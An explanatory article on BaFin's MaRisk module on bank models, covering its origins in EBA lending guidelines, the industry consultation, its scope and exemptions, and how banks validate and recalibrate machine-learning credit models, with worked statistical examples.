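# BaFin's 2023 rules on bank models and how they apply to machine learning

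## How BaFin came to write a rule on models

German banks organise their risk management according to MaRisk (*Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement*, Minimum Requirements for Risk Management). This circular is issued by BaFin, the Federal Financial Supervisory Authority, which supervises banks, insurers and securities markets in Germany. In June 2023 BaFin added a module on models, the quantitative methods a bank uses to turn data into estimates of risk. The module covers both simple formulas and machine learning, in which an algorithm learns the relationship between inputs and outputs from data. Banks must use sound data, check their models regularly and be able to explain the results. BaFin first numbered the module AT 4.3.5; since 30 June 2026 it has been AT 4.3.4.

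### MaRisk and the two pillars

BaFin supervises banks jointly with the Bundesbank, Germany's central bank. Broadly, the Bundesbank monitors banks day to day, while BaFin issues the rules and makes the binding decisions.

The German Banking Act (*Kreditwesengesetz*) requires banks to manage their risks appropriately, but leaves terms such as "appropriately" open. BaFin uses MaRisk, a circular it first issued in 2005, to announce how it will apply these terms in practice, according to BaFin's *MaRisk* (2023), an article by two members of its staff. The circular is not a statute, so an examiner who objects to a bank's models ultimately relies on the Act, as BaFin interprets it in MaRisk. BaFin presents the circular as flexible enough for every bank to apply in its own way. The consultancy KPMG (2023) was less sure. It counted about 125 pages after the 2023 amendment and thought that the many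 direct references to European guidelines left banks less discretion than before.

The circular has a general part (AT, for *Allgemeiner Teil*) and a special part (BT), each divided into modules. Modules consist of numbered paragraphs (Tz.), many with an explanation (*Erläuterung*) that defines a term, gives an example or makes an exception. The explanations can matter as much as the paragraphs. For example, the banks objected to the reach of the draft module on models in the Bundesverband deutscher Banken's *Stellungnahme BaFin-Konsultation 06/2022* (2022). They directed the objection at "AT 4.3.5, Tz. 1, Erläuterung" because BaFin had put the exemptions there.

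Banking supervision also distinguishes two "pillars". Pillar 1 is the minimum capital each bank must hold by law. A bank may calculate parts of it with internal models, but only after the supervisor has approved them under the EU's Capital Requirements Regulation (CRR). Pillar 2 covers the bank's own risk management and the supervision of it, and this is where MaRisk applies. Under Pillar 2, a bank can start using a system that warns of borrowers in trouble, for example, without anyone at BaFin having seen it. The supervisor may first see such a model during an inspection, so a lot depends on what the bank has checked and documented beforehand.

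### The European lending guidelines

Much of the module's content comes from the European Banking Authority (EBA), the EU agency that works towards common supervisory standards. The EBA's *Guidelines on loan origination and monitoring* (2020) cover how banks grant loans and monitor them until repayment, and aim to promote both sound banking and consumer protection. Such guidelines take effect through national authorities, and in Germany BaFin implements them largely through circulars such as MaRisk.

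The EBA had to decide how far lenders could leave credit decisions to software. In the consultation on its draft, lenders pointed out that small consumer loans, especially those sold online or at the till, depended heavily on automatic tools. In its answers to the comments, EBA (2020) accepted automatic models such as scorecards for small loans, provided they met certain governance requirements.

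Two sections of the guidelines contain requirements for models and the technology around them. Section 4.3.3 concerns "technology-enabled innovation" in granting credit. As reproduced in Open Risk Manual's *Technology-enabled innovation for credit granting*, a page of a reference wiki on risk management, it asks a bank to:

- reflect the risks of the technology in its risk management and controls, in proportion to how complex the methods are and how widely it uses them;
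- make sure that its management body understands the technology, its limits and its effect on lending;
- understand the underlying models, and keep them traceable, auditable and robust;
- choose models that fit their task, and consider an interpretable one where users will need explanations;
- know the quality of the input data, and detect and prevent bias in credit decisions;
- monitor performance continuously and correct problems in good time.

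Section 4.3.4 covers automated models that assess creditworthiness or take credit decisions. According to the Open Risk Manual's wiki page *Creditworthiness Assessment Model*, the bank needs internal procedures against bias and bad input data, and must regularly assess the model's output, including by backtesting (comparing past estimates with what then happened). It also needs rules for overrides, in which a person replaces the model's result, and for escalating doubtful cases. Its documentation must cover the method, the assumptions, the data, how the output is used in the decision, and how the bank monitors the effect of automated decisions on the quality of the whole portfolio.

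All of this applies to lending. Neither section covered banks' use of the same technique to forecast liquidity.

### The German work on machine learning

BaFin had been working on machine learning separately since at least 2018, when it published a study of big data and artificial intelligence in finance. In March 2020 it explained why it did not want to approve algorithms in general. Instead, it wrote principles for firms to apply themselves, and published them on 15 June 2021 as *Big data and artificial intelligence*. The paper treats artificial intelligence as a combination of machine learning and big data. It begins with general principles, including that management must be clearly responsible for the algorithms a firm uses, and then sets out separate principles for developing an algorithm and for applying it. BaFin said the principles were meant to promote responsible use and make the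 risks easier to control.

Those principles addressed decision-making across the financial sector. A month later, BaFin and the Bundesbank published a consultation paper on a narrower subject, the models that banks and insurers use to measure and manage risk. *Maschinelles Lernen in Risikomodellen* ("Machine learning in risk models", 2021) contained 17 questions. It covered both pillars and left out ethics and consumer protection.

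The two authorities did not strictly define machine learning in the paper, arguing that there were too many different approaches and no clear line between them and traditional statistics. They said an examiner should instead look at which typical characteristics of machine learning a method has, and how strongly it shows them. A footnote compares this to the duck test.

The characteristics of the method and the data together determine how complex the procedure is, and so the risk that the model is wrong. The examiner considers how wide a range of relationships the method can learn, how complicated the training is, how often the model adapts to new data, and the source, type and quantity of the data. How the output is used determines how much an error would matter. A method that only prepares data for another model needs less scrutiny than one at the core of a rating system, and a result that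 people review needs less than one that triggers a decision automatically. The paper also lists outsourcing and IT infrastructure, but these do not affect how intensively the supervisor inspects, because existing rules on bank IT already cover them.

Two invented rating systems illustrate the method. Both estimate the probability that a borrower will default. The first applies logistic regression, a standard statistical technique, to a handful of variables from tables. The second uses a neural network with several layers and many variables, some drawn from unstructured data such as text, and combines the result with those of classical models. The network scores higher on most of the characteristics, so it would get more attention. But the same scales apply to both systems, and the authorities describe machine learning and classical approaches as a continuum.

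### What the industry answered

The answers came from the central associations of banking and insurance, individual banks and insurers, consultancies and technology companies. *Machine learning in risk models*, BaFin and the Bundesbank's February 2022 summary, reported broad approval for doing without a definition of machine learning and for technology-neutral supervision, which applies the same requirements whatever technique a model uses.

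Firms were already using machine learning to detect money laundering and fraud, analyse loan applications and price products, but they rarely used it in Pillar 1 models. Some ran a machine-learning model as a "challenger" to check the results of an approved model. The German Banking Industry Committee (*Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft*), the joint body of the banking associations, also reported limited use in its answers to the questionnaire that BaFin and the Bundesbank had sent out with the paper. It wrote that banks were trying the methods for selecting variables, building benchmarks for credit-risk models and valuing complex derivatives.

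In the paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank asked how far the requirements for automated credit decisions in the EBA guidelines would also suit other machine-learning methods in Pillar 2, and whether they should adopt them there. The module BaFin wrote a year later broadly followed this idea. The Committee replied that the requirements could be carried over, because a bank's data requirements should not change with its method. According to BaFin and the Bundesbank's summary, the banking respondents as a whole considered the EBA requirements appropriate and risk-oriented, and expressed no concern about applying them to all machine-learning methods in Pillar 2.

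The industry also had complaints, and one of them was mistranslated. The Committee wrote in German that examiners were demanding a degree of traceability and measurability that did not seem warranted (*nicht geboten scheint*). The English summary has what is evidently the same sentence, but with a degree of transparency "that does not appear to be available". A reader of the English version would think the banks were admitting that they could not meet the standard, when they were objecting that it was too high.

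### From the draft to the final text

BaFin prepared the module as part of the seventh amendment to MaRisk, which also dealt with sustainability risks, banks' own real estate and trading from home. It discussed the amendment beforehand with its MaRisk expert committee of supervisors and industry representatives. The minutes of one meeting, the Bundesbank's *Protokoll zur virtuellen Sitzung des Fachgremiums MaRisk am 24.06.2022* (2022), omit this discussion because its results were due to go into the draft.

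BaFin published the draft on 26 September 2022 and planned four weeks for comments, which it then extended. More than 120 companies and associations replied. The German Banking Industry Committee replied on 4 November and asked for at least a year from the final text to implement all the changes. It argued that risk departments were already fully occupied and that changes to IT systems took a long time to prepare. It also wanted to discuss in advance which requirements BaFin would treat as new and which as clarifications. BaFin usually applies clarifications at once and allows a transitional period only for new requirements.

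On the second point, the banks at least got advance notice. KPMG reports that BaFin told the associations on 13 April 2023 how it would probably draw the line. But the banks did not get the year they had asked for. The amended circular took effect on 29 June 2023, and they had until 1 January 2024 to meet the new requirements, about six months from the final text and less than nine from the April notice.

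### Was there a gap to close?

In its August 2023 article, BaFin argued that the module filled "a regulatory gap" because neither the European guidelines nor MaRisk had sufficiently covered technologies such as artificial intelligence and machine learning.

This is surprising given the consultation. Eighteen months earlier, most respondents had called the existing rules a sufficient framework for machine learning and, according to BaFin's *Machine learning in risk models* (2022), saw no need for fundamental reform. BaFin and the Bundesbank had themselves written in the 2021 paper that the existing rules largely carried over to machine learning, and that the EBA's requirements for automated lending matched the German approach.

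The respondents' view should carry somewhat less weight because most of them were firms that would have to follow any new rule, or that sold services to such firms. The summary also does not give the number of respondents. They were most confident about Pillar 1, where detailed rules on internal models had existed for years. For Pillar 2, the authorities could cite only general principles of risk management and IT.

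BaFin's claim is too sweeping as well. The EBA guidelines have a whole section on technology-enabled innovation, and the same BaFin article calls their requirements for risk management models "very extensive", but they apply only to lending. BaFin is right that there was a gap if it means that no written rule dealt specifically with models elsewhere in a bank's risk management, and the module closed that gap. The consultancy PwC Deutschland read the final text in much the same way. In *7. MaRisk-Novelle* (2023), it wrote that BaFin had implemented the EBA's two sections and extended them beyond credit, with the first general definition of a model in German supervisory law.

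In 2021 BaFin and the Bundesbank had asked only about other machine-learning methods, and the banks had not objected. But the module applies to models of every kind, and in November 2022 the Bundesverband deutscher Banken, writing for the whole industry, protested "once again" that this went well beyond the EBA guidelines. The banks had a point, but they had helped to cause the broad scope. They had agreed that nobody should define machine learning and that rules should be technology-neutral, so BaFin could hardly have written a rule for machine learning alone.

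## Which models and banks the rule covers

A bank or examiner checking whether the module applies to a model starts with paragraph 1 and its explanation. This section discusses the wording of 29 May 2024, as it appears in BaFin's *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), the official comparison of the old and new circulars.

### What counts as a model

Paragraph 1 applies the requirements to models that a bank uses in the processes MaRisk regulates. These processes include lending, trading, the bank's own real-estate business and the management of its credit, market, liquidity and operational risks. A model that predicts which customers will open a savings account would probably not be covered, because MaRisk does not regulate marketing.

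BaFin defines a model as a quantitative method, system or approach that applies statistical or mathematical theories, techniques and assumptions to turn input data into "quantitative estimates" (*quantitative Schätzungen*). A spreadsheet that projects how many of a bank's loans will default is therefore a model, but one that only adds up the outstanding loans is presumably not, because it doesn't estimate anything. The consultancy Deloitte noted in its *Financial Services News 12/2022* that the draft definition closely followed SR 11-7, the US Federal Reserve's 2011 guidance on model risk.

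BaFin lists several examples:

- models for granting and processing loans;
- risk classification procedures, which sort borrowers into grades;
- methods for quantifying risk when a bank works out whether its capital can bear its risks;
- stress tests;
- models for valuing or pricing assets.

What matters is that the bank bases decisions on the model. It makes no difference whether the bank or another firm developed it.

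BaFin says the requirements also apply to automated models, technology-enabled innovation and artificial intelligence, but it doesn't define these terms. Deloitte read this as clarifying that the same rules apply to every technology, and saw it as a sign that supervisors were increasingly accepting such models. A bank therefore rarely has to decide whether a model is AI to know whether the module applies. That decision matters more under paragraph 6, which requires models to be explainable, particularly those with characteristics of AI.

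Finally, BaFin excludes models that fall within the scope of the CRR.

### How strict the requirements are

The requirements depend on the model's complexity, its importance in the bank's risk management, and the risks of using it. BaFin says this applies especially to explainability. According to Deloitte, the 2022 draft already adjusted the explainability requirement to risk and importance. The final 2023 text adds complexity and applies all three criteria to the whole module. *MaRisk-Novelle 2023* (Schacht and Heuter, 2023) compares the draft with the final text and counts the notes on proportionality as one of only two changes to the module.

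BaFin gives no scores or thresholds, so the bank has to weigh the criteria itself and be ready to defend the result. BaFin also does not say which criterion should prevail when they conflict. For example, a one-line formula may determine how much capital the whole bank sets aside, while a large neural network may only flag unusual entries for a person to review. The closest guide is still the 2021 consultation paper, which has separate scales for the complexity of a method and the use of its output.

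Proportionality presumably cannot remove the requirements entirely, because BaFin writes of adjusting them, not waiving them. Stricter rules elsewhere in MaRisk also still apply. BaFin refers to additional requirements for risk-bearing capacity calculations, stress tests, market risk and liquidity risk, so the module is only a minimum for models used in these areas.

### Four cases

Suppose a savings bank with €400 million of business loans runs its recession stress test in a spreadsheet. In a normal year, it expects 2% of the loans to default and to lose 40% of the defaulted amount, or €3.2 million. For a severe recession, it assumes that 5% will default, which raises the loss to €8 million. Although the arithmetic is simple, the spreadsheet is a model under BaFin's rule because it turns data and assumptions into an estimate. BaFin also names stress tests among its examples of models.

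How much work this involves is a matter of judgement. The formula is easy to follow, so it needs little explanation. The assumed 5% deserves much more attention, especially if the bank uses the result to decide how much capital to hold. However simple the calculation is, the bank must review it at least once a year under the separate module on stress tests (AT 4.3.3). For some stress tests, BaFin accepts a purely written analysis of what could ruin the bank. Such an analysis seems to fall outside the module on models because it contains no quantitative estimate.

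If a bank licenses a machine-learning score for consumer loans from a software company and rejects applicants below a certain score, the text clearly covers that use, since it mentions lending models, third-party models and artificial intelligence. The bank also cannot refer an examiner to the vendor, because paragraph 2 makes the bank responsible for its choice of model.

The rule is less clear about a credit bureau that keeps its model and sends the bank only a score for each applicant. BaFin's explanation refers to "bank-internal" models (*bankinterne Modelle*), and a bureau's model is arguably not internal to any bank. On that reading, the score would be input data, so the bank would have to ensure its quality under paragraph 3 but would not have to validate the bureau's model. This is plausible if the score is one of many inputs to the bank's own scorecard. It is much less plausible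 if the bank decides who gets a loan by the score alone, because it is then in effect using the bureau's model to make its decisions.

Banks normally use an approved rating model for both capital and lending, because the CRR lets a bank calculate capital from its own ratings only if those ratings also play an essential role in its risk management and credit approval. BaFin excludes models within the scope of the CRR without distinguishing between their uses, so, read literally, the approved model is outside the module even when a loan officer relies on it. This also seems the better reading, because otherwise nearly every approved rating model would come back under the module through its use in lending, and the exclusion would achieve very little.

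But if the bank adjusts the model for loan pricing and does not use the adjusted version for capital, that version is best treated as a separate model, which the module covers. A bank that calculates its capital with the CRR's standard risk weights, and uses its own rating model only for lending, cannot rely on the exclusion. The rest of MaRisk still applies to rating models that are excluded from this module.

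The hardest case is a language model that summarises loan files for credit officers. Under the definition, it is not a model, because its output is text rather than a quantitative estimate. It calculates probabilities for the next word, but the bank does not use them. However, BaFin also says that the requirements apply to "artificial intelligence", without adding that the AI must meet the definition. An examiner could read this as extending the module to every kind of AI.

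The narrower reading fits the rest of the module better. The module is titled "Use of models", and paragraph 6 refers to models that have characteristics of AI, which suggests that BaFin regards AI as a property of some models rather than a separate category. But BaFin has not settled the point in the text, and a small change in what the system does can change the answer. If the system suggests a risk grade or a probability of default, it produces an estimate and the module applies. If it extracts a borrower's income and passes it to a scorecard, the bank must ensure the quality of that figure as part of the scorecard's data. Even a plain summary can omit a missed payment and mislead the credit officer, so a bank would be unwise to leave summaries unchecked just because the system is not formally a model.

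### What the banks wanted to exempt

The German Banking Industry Committee complained in its letter of 4 November 2022, coordinated by the Bundesverband deutscher Banken, that extending the requirements beyond lending would burden banks. It also asked for three exemptions.

The draft excluded only CRR models that needed supervisory approval. It still covered models that the CRR prescribes but nobody has to approve, such as those for operational risk (losses from failed processes, human error or external events). Banks also use these models' results in their capital planning, to check whether they will continue to meet the legal minimum. The Committee argued that such models, by their nature, could not be validated. This is reasonable, because a bank that found a prescribed formula inaccurate could not change it.

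BaFin dropped the approval condition, which made the exclusion broader than in the draft, though Schacht and Heuter call the change a clarification. The exclusion is also broader than the Committee's proposal, which covered only models that the CRR prescribes or that need approval.

The new wording may be too wide. The CRR also has rules on using models to value trading positions, yet BaFin lists valuation models among those the module covers. This wording and that list are easiest to reconcile if "the scope of the CRR" means models that determine a bank's legal capital requirement, but BaFin does not say so.

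The Committee also wanted to exempt models that banks use to validate other models. It warned of an endless loop in which every validation model would need another one to validate it. BaFin did not add this exemption. The risk of such a loop is limited because much of validation compares estimates with actual outcomes, which doesn't require a second model. Where banks do use a second model, proportionality should allow a brief check of it. The exemption would also have excluded from the rule some of the machine learning that banks were already using, such as the "challenger" models in BaFin and the Bundesbank's summary.

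Finally, the Committee asked BaFin to exempt comparatively simple and transparent models that were conservative enough for their purpose, meaning they tend to overstate risk. It pointed to a similar provision for simple methods in the MaRisk module on risk-bearing capacity. The later text does not include this exemption either. A bank can do less for a simple model, but it still has to justify the model's assumptions and review the model regularly.

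BaFin's approach creates more paperwork, but this is justified because a model that was conservative when the bank built it may not stay conservative. In the spreadsheet example, an assumed default rate of 5% might look cautious for years, until a recession pushed actual defaults to 7%.

### Had the banks already agreed?

The 2022 objection to the rule's breadth is partly at odds with the banks' 2021 answers, in which they raised no concerns about applying the EBA's requirements to machine learning throughout Pillar 2. It contradicts those answers if it was also about machine learning outside lending, such as a neural network that forecasts liquidity.

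This contradiction does not arise for traditional models, because the authorities had not asked about them. The Committee's reply to BaFin and the Bundesbank was also narrower than the published summary suggests. In it, the Committee argued only from the standards for data and made no similar argument for validation or explainability.

One passage in the same reply does weaken the banks' case. The Committee wrote that supervisors should generally treat machine learning like established statistical models. If so, and if machine learning outside lending must meet the EBA's requirements, then classical models must meet them too, which is roughly what BaFin later required. The Committee had instead concluded that supervisors generally did not need to change their practice. But applying the EBA's requirements only to machine learning would contradict the equal treatment it had asked for.

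The banks had a stronger case about the burden. Deloitte, which sells advice on the subject, reported from a 2021 survey that banks consistently included Pillar 1 models in their model risk management but often left out other methods of quantifying risk. It recommended that banks without a model inventory draw one up using BaFin's definition. For many banks, the module therefore meant finding and checking models that they had not managed as models before.

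### The ninth amendment

On 30 June 2026 BaFin published the ninth amendment to MaRisk. It cut the circular by about a third, according to the legal blog Regulation Tomorrow (2026). In its cover letter to *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), BaFin said it wanted to rely more on principles and make the circular much less complex, but had not generally lowered its requirements. The new version took effect immediately, with a transitional period until 1 January 2027 for any additional requirements.

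The module on models hardly changed. It has a new number because BaFin deleted the module before it, on managing and aggregating risk data, which had applied only to significant banks. BaFin also updated the cross-references and made minor wording changes, such as using a different German word for granting loans. The definition, examples, mention of AI, CRR exclusion and proportionality criteria are the same in substance. BaFin probably had little to cut, because the module consisted of six short paragraphs of general principles.

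The industry did comment on the module during the consultation. In Die Deutsche Kreditwirtschaft's *Stellungnahme BaFin-Konsultation 02/2026 9. MaRisk-Novelle* (2026), dated 8 May, the Committee made several suggestions:

- accept simpler evidence and documentation for less important or standardised methods;
- define "regularly" as at least every three years, and whenever there is a specific reason;
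- confirm that external service providers may carry out the checks;
- merge paragraphs 2 and 5, which both require regular checks;
- correct a wrong cross-reference to the rules on liquidity risk.

BaFin corrected the cross-reference but adopted none of the other suggestions for the module. The request for simpler evidence was a milder version of the exemption for simple models that the banks had wanted in 2022. The Committee did not repeat its objection to the module's breadth. By then banks had worked with the module for almost three years, and most of their comments were about the effort of checking models.

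The bigger change is that MaRisk no longer applies to significant institutions, the mostly large banks that the European Central Bank (ECB) supervises directly. BaFin's current circular, *Mindestanforderungen an das Risikomanagement* (2026), excludes them, so BaFin's rule on models no longer binds the banks that probably have the most complex ones. This goes further than the Committee's 2022 request for BaFin to confirm that the ECB's often stricter requirements took precedence for these banks wherever the two differed. Regulation Tomorrow expects that some significant banks may voluntarily keep following parts of MaRisk.

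Among the remaining banks, BaFin now distinguishes "small" institutions, which the CRR classes as small and non-complex, from "very small" ones, whose total assets averaged no more than €1 billion over four years. Both get specific relief in several modules, but not in the one on models. A very small bank with a complicated machine-learning score must therefore start from the same paragraphs as a much larger one. It may have fewer models to check, though, because it can, for example, skip separate stress tests for each type of risk if its overall stress test covers those risks.

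### Other rules for the same models

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, except for those that detect fraud. The bought-in consumer score would therefore fall under both the Act and MaRisk, while a score for companies would not be high-risk on this ground. An amendment has postponed the duties for these high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review's "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force" of July 2026. The Act is also meant to protect the people being assessed, so a score that predicts defaults accurately enough for the bank's risk management could still fail to meet the Act's requirements.

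The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), another EU regulation, covers the security and reliability of financial firms' IT. BaFin has published non-binding guidance on managing the IT risks of AI under DORA. The guidance concerns whether a system is secure and under control, not whether its estimates are accurate, so it can be relevant to the language model that summarises loan files even if it is not a model under MaRisk. DORA can also apply to the contract for a bought-in score. Regulation Tomorrow notes that IT services subject to DORA's rules on outside providers no longer fall under the MaRisk module on outsourcing. The MaRisk module on models still applies to the score itself.

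## Choosing, checking and monitoring a machine-learning model

BaFin published a study of algorithms in lending on 12 July 2023, two weeks after issuing the final module and before banks had to comply with it. For the study, BaFin's experts on banking supervision, consumer protection and financial technology analysed its data on the banks that the ECB does not supervise directly during 2022. They also asked banking associations, IT service providers and credit agencies to explain their systems.

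According to BaFin's *When an algorithm decides on the loan* (2023), banks automated small loans the most. Some banks granted instalment loans without involving an employee, except to new customers. BaFin found no fully automated mortgage lending, because employees still had to check the data and the property's value. For corporate loans above a certain size, MaRisk requires employees to assess the risk and a second person to agree.

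Banks mostly used old techniques, typically logistic regression, which adds up weighted characteristics of the borrower and converts the total into a probability of default. BaFin counts this as machine learning, although the 2021 consultation paper had used it as the example of a conventional method. But most banks or their associations developed their systems with outside providers, and those providers increasingly used newer methods.

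The main risk BaFin describes is unbalanced training data. If the past loans a model learns from do not represent future applicants, the model may disadvantage some groups. BaFin found only a few rating procedures that discriminated, for example by gender, and banks had since revised them. Banks had also stopped using characteristics such as residence and origin. This doesn't fully solve the problem, because banks must consider borrowers' finances, and income and wealth are correlated with those characteristics.

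BaFin does not say how many banks or procedures it examined, or how accurate the models were. The study is therefore better evidence of which methods banks used in 2022 than of how well those methods worked.

### Choosing a model

Paragraph 2 makes the bank responsible for choosing its models. BaFin's wording of 29 May 2024 requires a bank to give clear reasons for a model's assumptions, assess whether the model is appropriate and suitable before using it, and check this regularly afterwards. The bank must know enough about the model's design to do so, especially its main assumptions, parameters and data.

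In a traditional model, someone has usually chosen the assumptions one by one, for example, that default becomes less likely as income rises. With machine learning, the bank instead has to justify the type of algorithm, the variables, the years of data and the definition of default. If the bank chooses a model that is hard to understand, it should also be able to show that the model predicts better than a simple one.

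The check before use matters more for machine learning because of overfitting, in which a model learns coincidences in its training data. Among hundreds of variables, a few will match past defaults by chance. For example, people who applied on a Tuesday may have defaulted more often. A flexible model can learn many such patterns and perform very well on the loans it was trained on, but fail on new ones. In the 2021 paper, BaFin and the Bundesbank warned that apparently good performance could hide such problems.

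The standard check for overfitting is to test the model on loans it did not see in training. If it separates good and bad borrowers much less well on these than on the training loans, it has probably overfitted. A bank should preferably hold back its most recent loans for this test, because the model will have to predict the future. BaFin and the Bundesbank also suggested comparing the model with traditional methods and trying it on extreme or artificial cases.

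They also pointed out that training a complex model has no unique solution and that the result can depend on chance, a weakness that a single test can miss. A bank can train the model several times on the same data and compare the scores. If the same applicant gets a 2% probability of default in one run and 5% in the next, the model is hardly suitable for deciding on that person's loan, even if both versions are equally accurate on average.

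Banks that buy their models can find it hard to meet the requirement to understand the design. A vendor may want to keep the details secret, and a small bank may have nobody who could judge them. The bank doesn't need the source code to meet paragraph 2, but it needs to know what data the vendor used, what the model predicts and where it works badly. If the vendor won't share this information, the bank should choose another model.

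### Data quality

Paragraph 3 requires procedures that ensure data quality and, in particular, find and correct weaknesses. BaFin does not limit this to the training data. The 2021 paper stated explicitly that banks must ensure data quality when they develop, validate and use a model.

If a data supplier starts delivering applicants' gross income instead of their net income, the model will still produce a score for everyone, and the scores may look plausible. One respondent to the 2021 consultation praised machine learning for giving meaningful output, to some extent, even when data were incomplete or disturbed. This tolerance is useful, but it can also hide a fault for months. The bank should therefore check the inputs too, for example by watching for sudden changes in the average of a variable or in the share of missing values.

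Training data can also be accurate but unsuitable. A bank can observe defaults only among the applicants it lent to, so it has little information about the kinds of people it used to reject. A model trained on those loans may be badly wrong about such people. Training on past decisions instead of past defaults would be worse, because the model would imitate the bank's loan officers, including their mistakes.

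The industry did not agree that machine learning needed special rules. But respondents unanimously wanted data to be as representative as possible, whatever the method, according to BaFin and the Bundesbank's 2022 summary. They also stressed that selecting suitable data took a lot of manual work and expertise. One respondent warned that automation might tempt firms to include variables without checking their quality or whether they were meaningfully related to the problem.

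The respondents were right that the principle is the same for every method. In practice, though, a person can examine ten variables in a scorecard but not a thousand in a neural network. To meet the same duty, a bank using the neural network therefore needs more automatic checks and a good reason for using so many variables.

### Using and overriding the results

Paragraph 4 requires the bank to have appropriate rules for using a model's results, including rules on overrides where relevant. *Baustelle Modellrisiko* (2025), by the consultancy Protiviti, concludes that banks must determine the range within which a model gives valid results. For example, a scoring model trained on employees' instalment loans may be unreliable for a self-employed person whose income varies from month to month. The rules should require a loan officer to assess such an applicant, because the model will still produce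 a score.

BaFin counts changes to a model's input and intermediate values as overrides, not only changes to the final result. A loan officer who enters a higher income because the applicant expects a pay rise is therefore overriding the model, just as much as one who improves the applicant's grade. Changes to the input are easier to miss, and if the bank records only changed grades, it may blame the model for errors that its staff introduced.

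A record of overrides is also an easy way to test the model. If officers keep lowering the grades of restaurants, the model may be missing something about restaurants. If the loans they upgraded default as often as the model first predicted, the officers were wrong to upgrade them.

Supervisors have asked for such records on environmental, social and governance risks. According to the Bundesbank's minutes of the MaRisk expert committee, *Protokoll der Sitzung des Fachgremiums MaRisk (FG MaRisk) am 17. Juni 2024* (2024), banks may use expert judgement to adjust estimates for such risks when the data do not yet reflect them. Banks must then categorise and analyse these overrides separately, to build up usable data over time. The supervisors were discussing models for legal capital, but said similar considerations applied to Pillar 2.

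### Regular validation

Paragraph 5 requires the bank to examine a model's limits critically and validate it regularly. Validation covers whether staff handle the results properly and whether the model is accurate enough for its use. The bank must also regularly analyse the quality of the results, especially the accuracy, stability and consistency of the method.

BaFin does not define accuracy, stability or consistency. Accuracy presumably means that predictions match what happens, and stability presumably means that results do not change sharply without good reason. Consistency could mean that the model treats similar borrowers alike, across branches and over time.

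How accurate a model must be depends on how the bank uses it. If a bank uses a score only to choose the best 1,000 of 5,000 applicants, the score has to rank them correctly, but the default probabilities can all be somewhat too low. If the bank also uses the score to set interest rates, probabilities that are too low will lead it to charge too little interest.

Paragraph 5 also does not specify who should validate the model. Protiviti notes that the module does not explicitly require independent validation. *Auswirkungen der 7. MaRisk-Novelle auf die Validierung* (Gruber, Heuter and Stepanek, 2024), an article from another consultancy, expects supervisors to carry over the practice from models of risk-bearing capacity, with an appropriate separation between developers and validators. The respondents in 2021 also generally wanted to keep the two separate but have them work together more closely.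 A very small bank may not have two people who understand the model, but someone other than the developer could still choose the tests and sign off the results.

"Regularly" is equally open to interpretation. Gruber and colleagues, whose firm sells validation services, expect a check before first use, then usually one a year, with additional checks after events such as a recalibration. The ninth amendment allows longer intervals elsewhere in MaRisk. According to Bundesbank and BaFin's briefing on the new version, *Die 10. MaRisk* (2026), banks can extend the validation cycle under the module on risk-bearing capacity to three years and can have central service providers validate bank-specific data.

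BaFin did not write the three-year interval into the module on models. That interval may be reasonable for a simple formula that rarely changes, but it is long for a machine-learning model when customers or data change quickly. In 2021, BaFin and the Bundesbank wanted internal validation of machine learning to focus more on continuous monitoring and not rely only on an annual check.

### An invented example

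Suppose a bank uses a machine-learning score for consumer loans. The score predicts that 200 of 10,000 loans (2.0%) will default within a year, but 260 do.

The bank first has to check whether the gap of 60 defaults could be bad luck. If defaults are independent, the standard deviation, the typical size of chance fluctuations, is √(10,000 × 0.02 × 0.98), or 14 defaults. The gap is more than four times that. If the score were right, chance would produce a gap this large in fewer than one in 10,000 such portfolios.

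But defaults are not independent, because a recession or the closure of a large local factory affects many borrowers at once. If every pair of loans has a correlation of ρ, the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is 1 + 9,999ρ times as large as it would be if defaults were independent. Even a correlation of 0.001 multiplies it by about 11 and raises the standard deviation to 46. The gap is then only 1.3 standard deviations, which is not unusual. A bank that assumes independence will therefore reject good models after a bad year, but it should have evidence for any correlation it assumes instead, because a high one can excuse almost any model.

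The bank can also check whether its borrowers have changed, without waiting for defaults. A common measure is the population stability index. For each band of scores, the bank subtracts the expected share of borrowers from the actual share and multiplies the difference by the natural logarithm of the ratio of the actual share to the expected share. It then adds up the results.

| Score band | Expected share | Actual share | Contribution to the index |
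|---|---|---|---|
| Highest risk | 20% | 30% | 0.04 |
| Medium risk | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Lowest risk | 30% | 20% | 0.04 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | 0.08 |

The share of borrowers in the riskiest band has risen by half, but the bank might overlook this because the index is below 0.1, which a common rule of thumb treats as stable. The index measures only the mix of scores, not whether the predictions are right. The change in mix doesn't explain the 60 extra defaults, because the predicted 200 already reflects the borrowers' actual bands.

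If the bank decides that the score is too optimistic, the simplest correction is to raise all the predictions together. Modellers usually do this by adding the same number to each prediction's log-odds, the natural logarithm of the probability of default divided by the probability of no default. Moving from 2.0% to 2.6% requires adding about 0.27. The same shift raises a prediction of 1% to 1.3%, and one of 5% to 6.4%.

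This recalibration does not change the ranking of applicants, but it can change decisions. If the bank rejects everyone above 6%, it would have accepted the applicant at 5% before the correction but will now reject them.

A uniform shift is also the wrong remedy if the error is not uniform. Suppose the bank granted 2,000 of the loans online and 8,000 in branches, and the score predicted 2% defaults in both groups. In the branches, 160 loans defaulted, as predicted. Online, 100 defaulted instead of 40. After the shift, the score would predict 208 defaults in the branches and 52 online. The total of 260 would be correct, but the score would overestimate defaults in the branches and still underestimate them online. The bank should therefore validate important groups of loans separately, and here it would probably have to retrain the model or stop using it for online loans.

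### Retraining and changing the model

In retraining, the algorithm relearns the relationships from newer data. Unlike a uniform shift, retraining may change the ranking of applicants, so one who used to look safer than another now looks riskier. The new version may be better, but the bank cannot assume its earlier test results still apply.

In its explanation of paragraph 5, BaFin addresses this under recalibration, which it says can strongly affect a model's assumptions and weightings. It requires the bank to examine whether the quality of the results changes. A uniform shift leaves the weightings unchanged, so BaFin presumably had more extensive adjustments in mind. In its lending study, BaFin also uses "recalibration" to mean readjusting a system with new training data. A bank would therefore be unwise to argue that retraining is exempt because it is not technically recalibration.

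Some machine-learning models can retrain themselves very often, or almost continuously. BaFin and the Bundesbank wrote in 2021 that banks should thoroughly justify the need for such frequent retraining. Banks have more freedom in Pillar 2, but the authorities still expected them to match the training cycle to the model's use and explain their choice. Newer data can improve predictions, but if the model changes every night, it is unclear which version the bank has validated.

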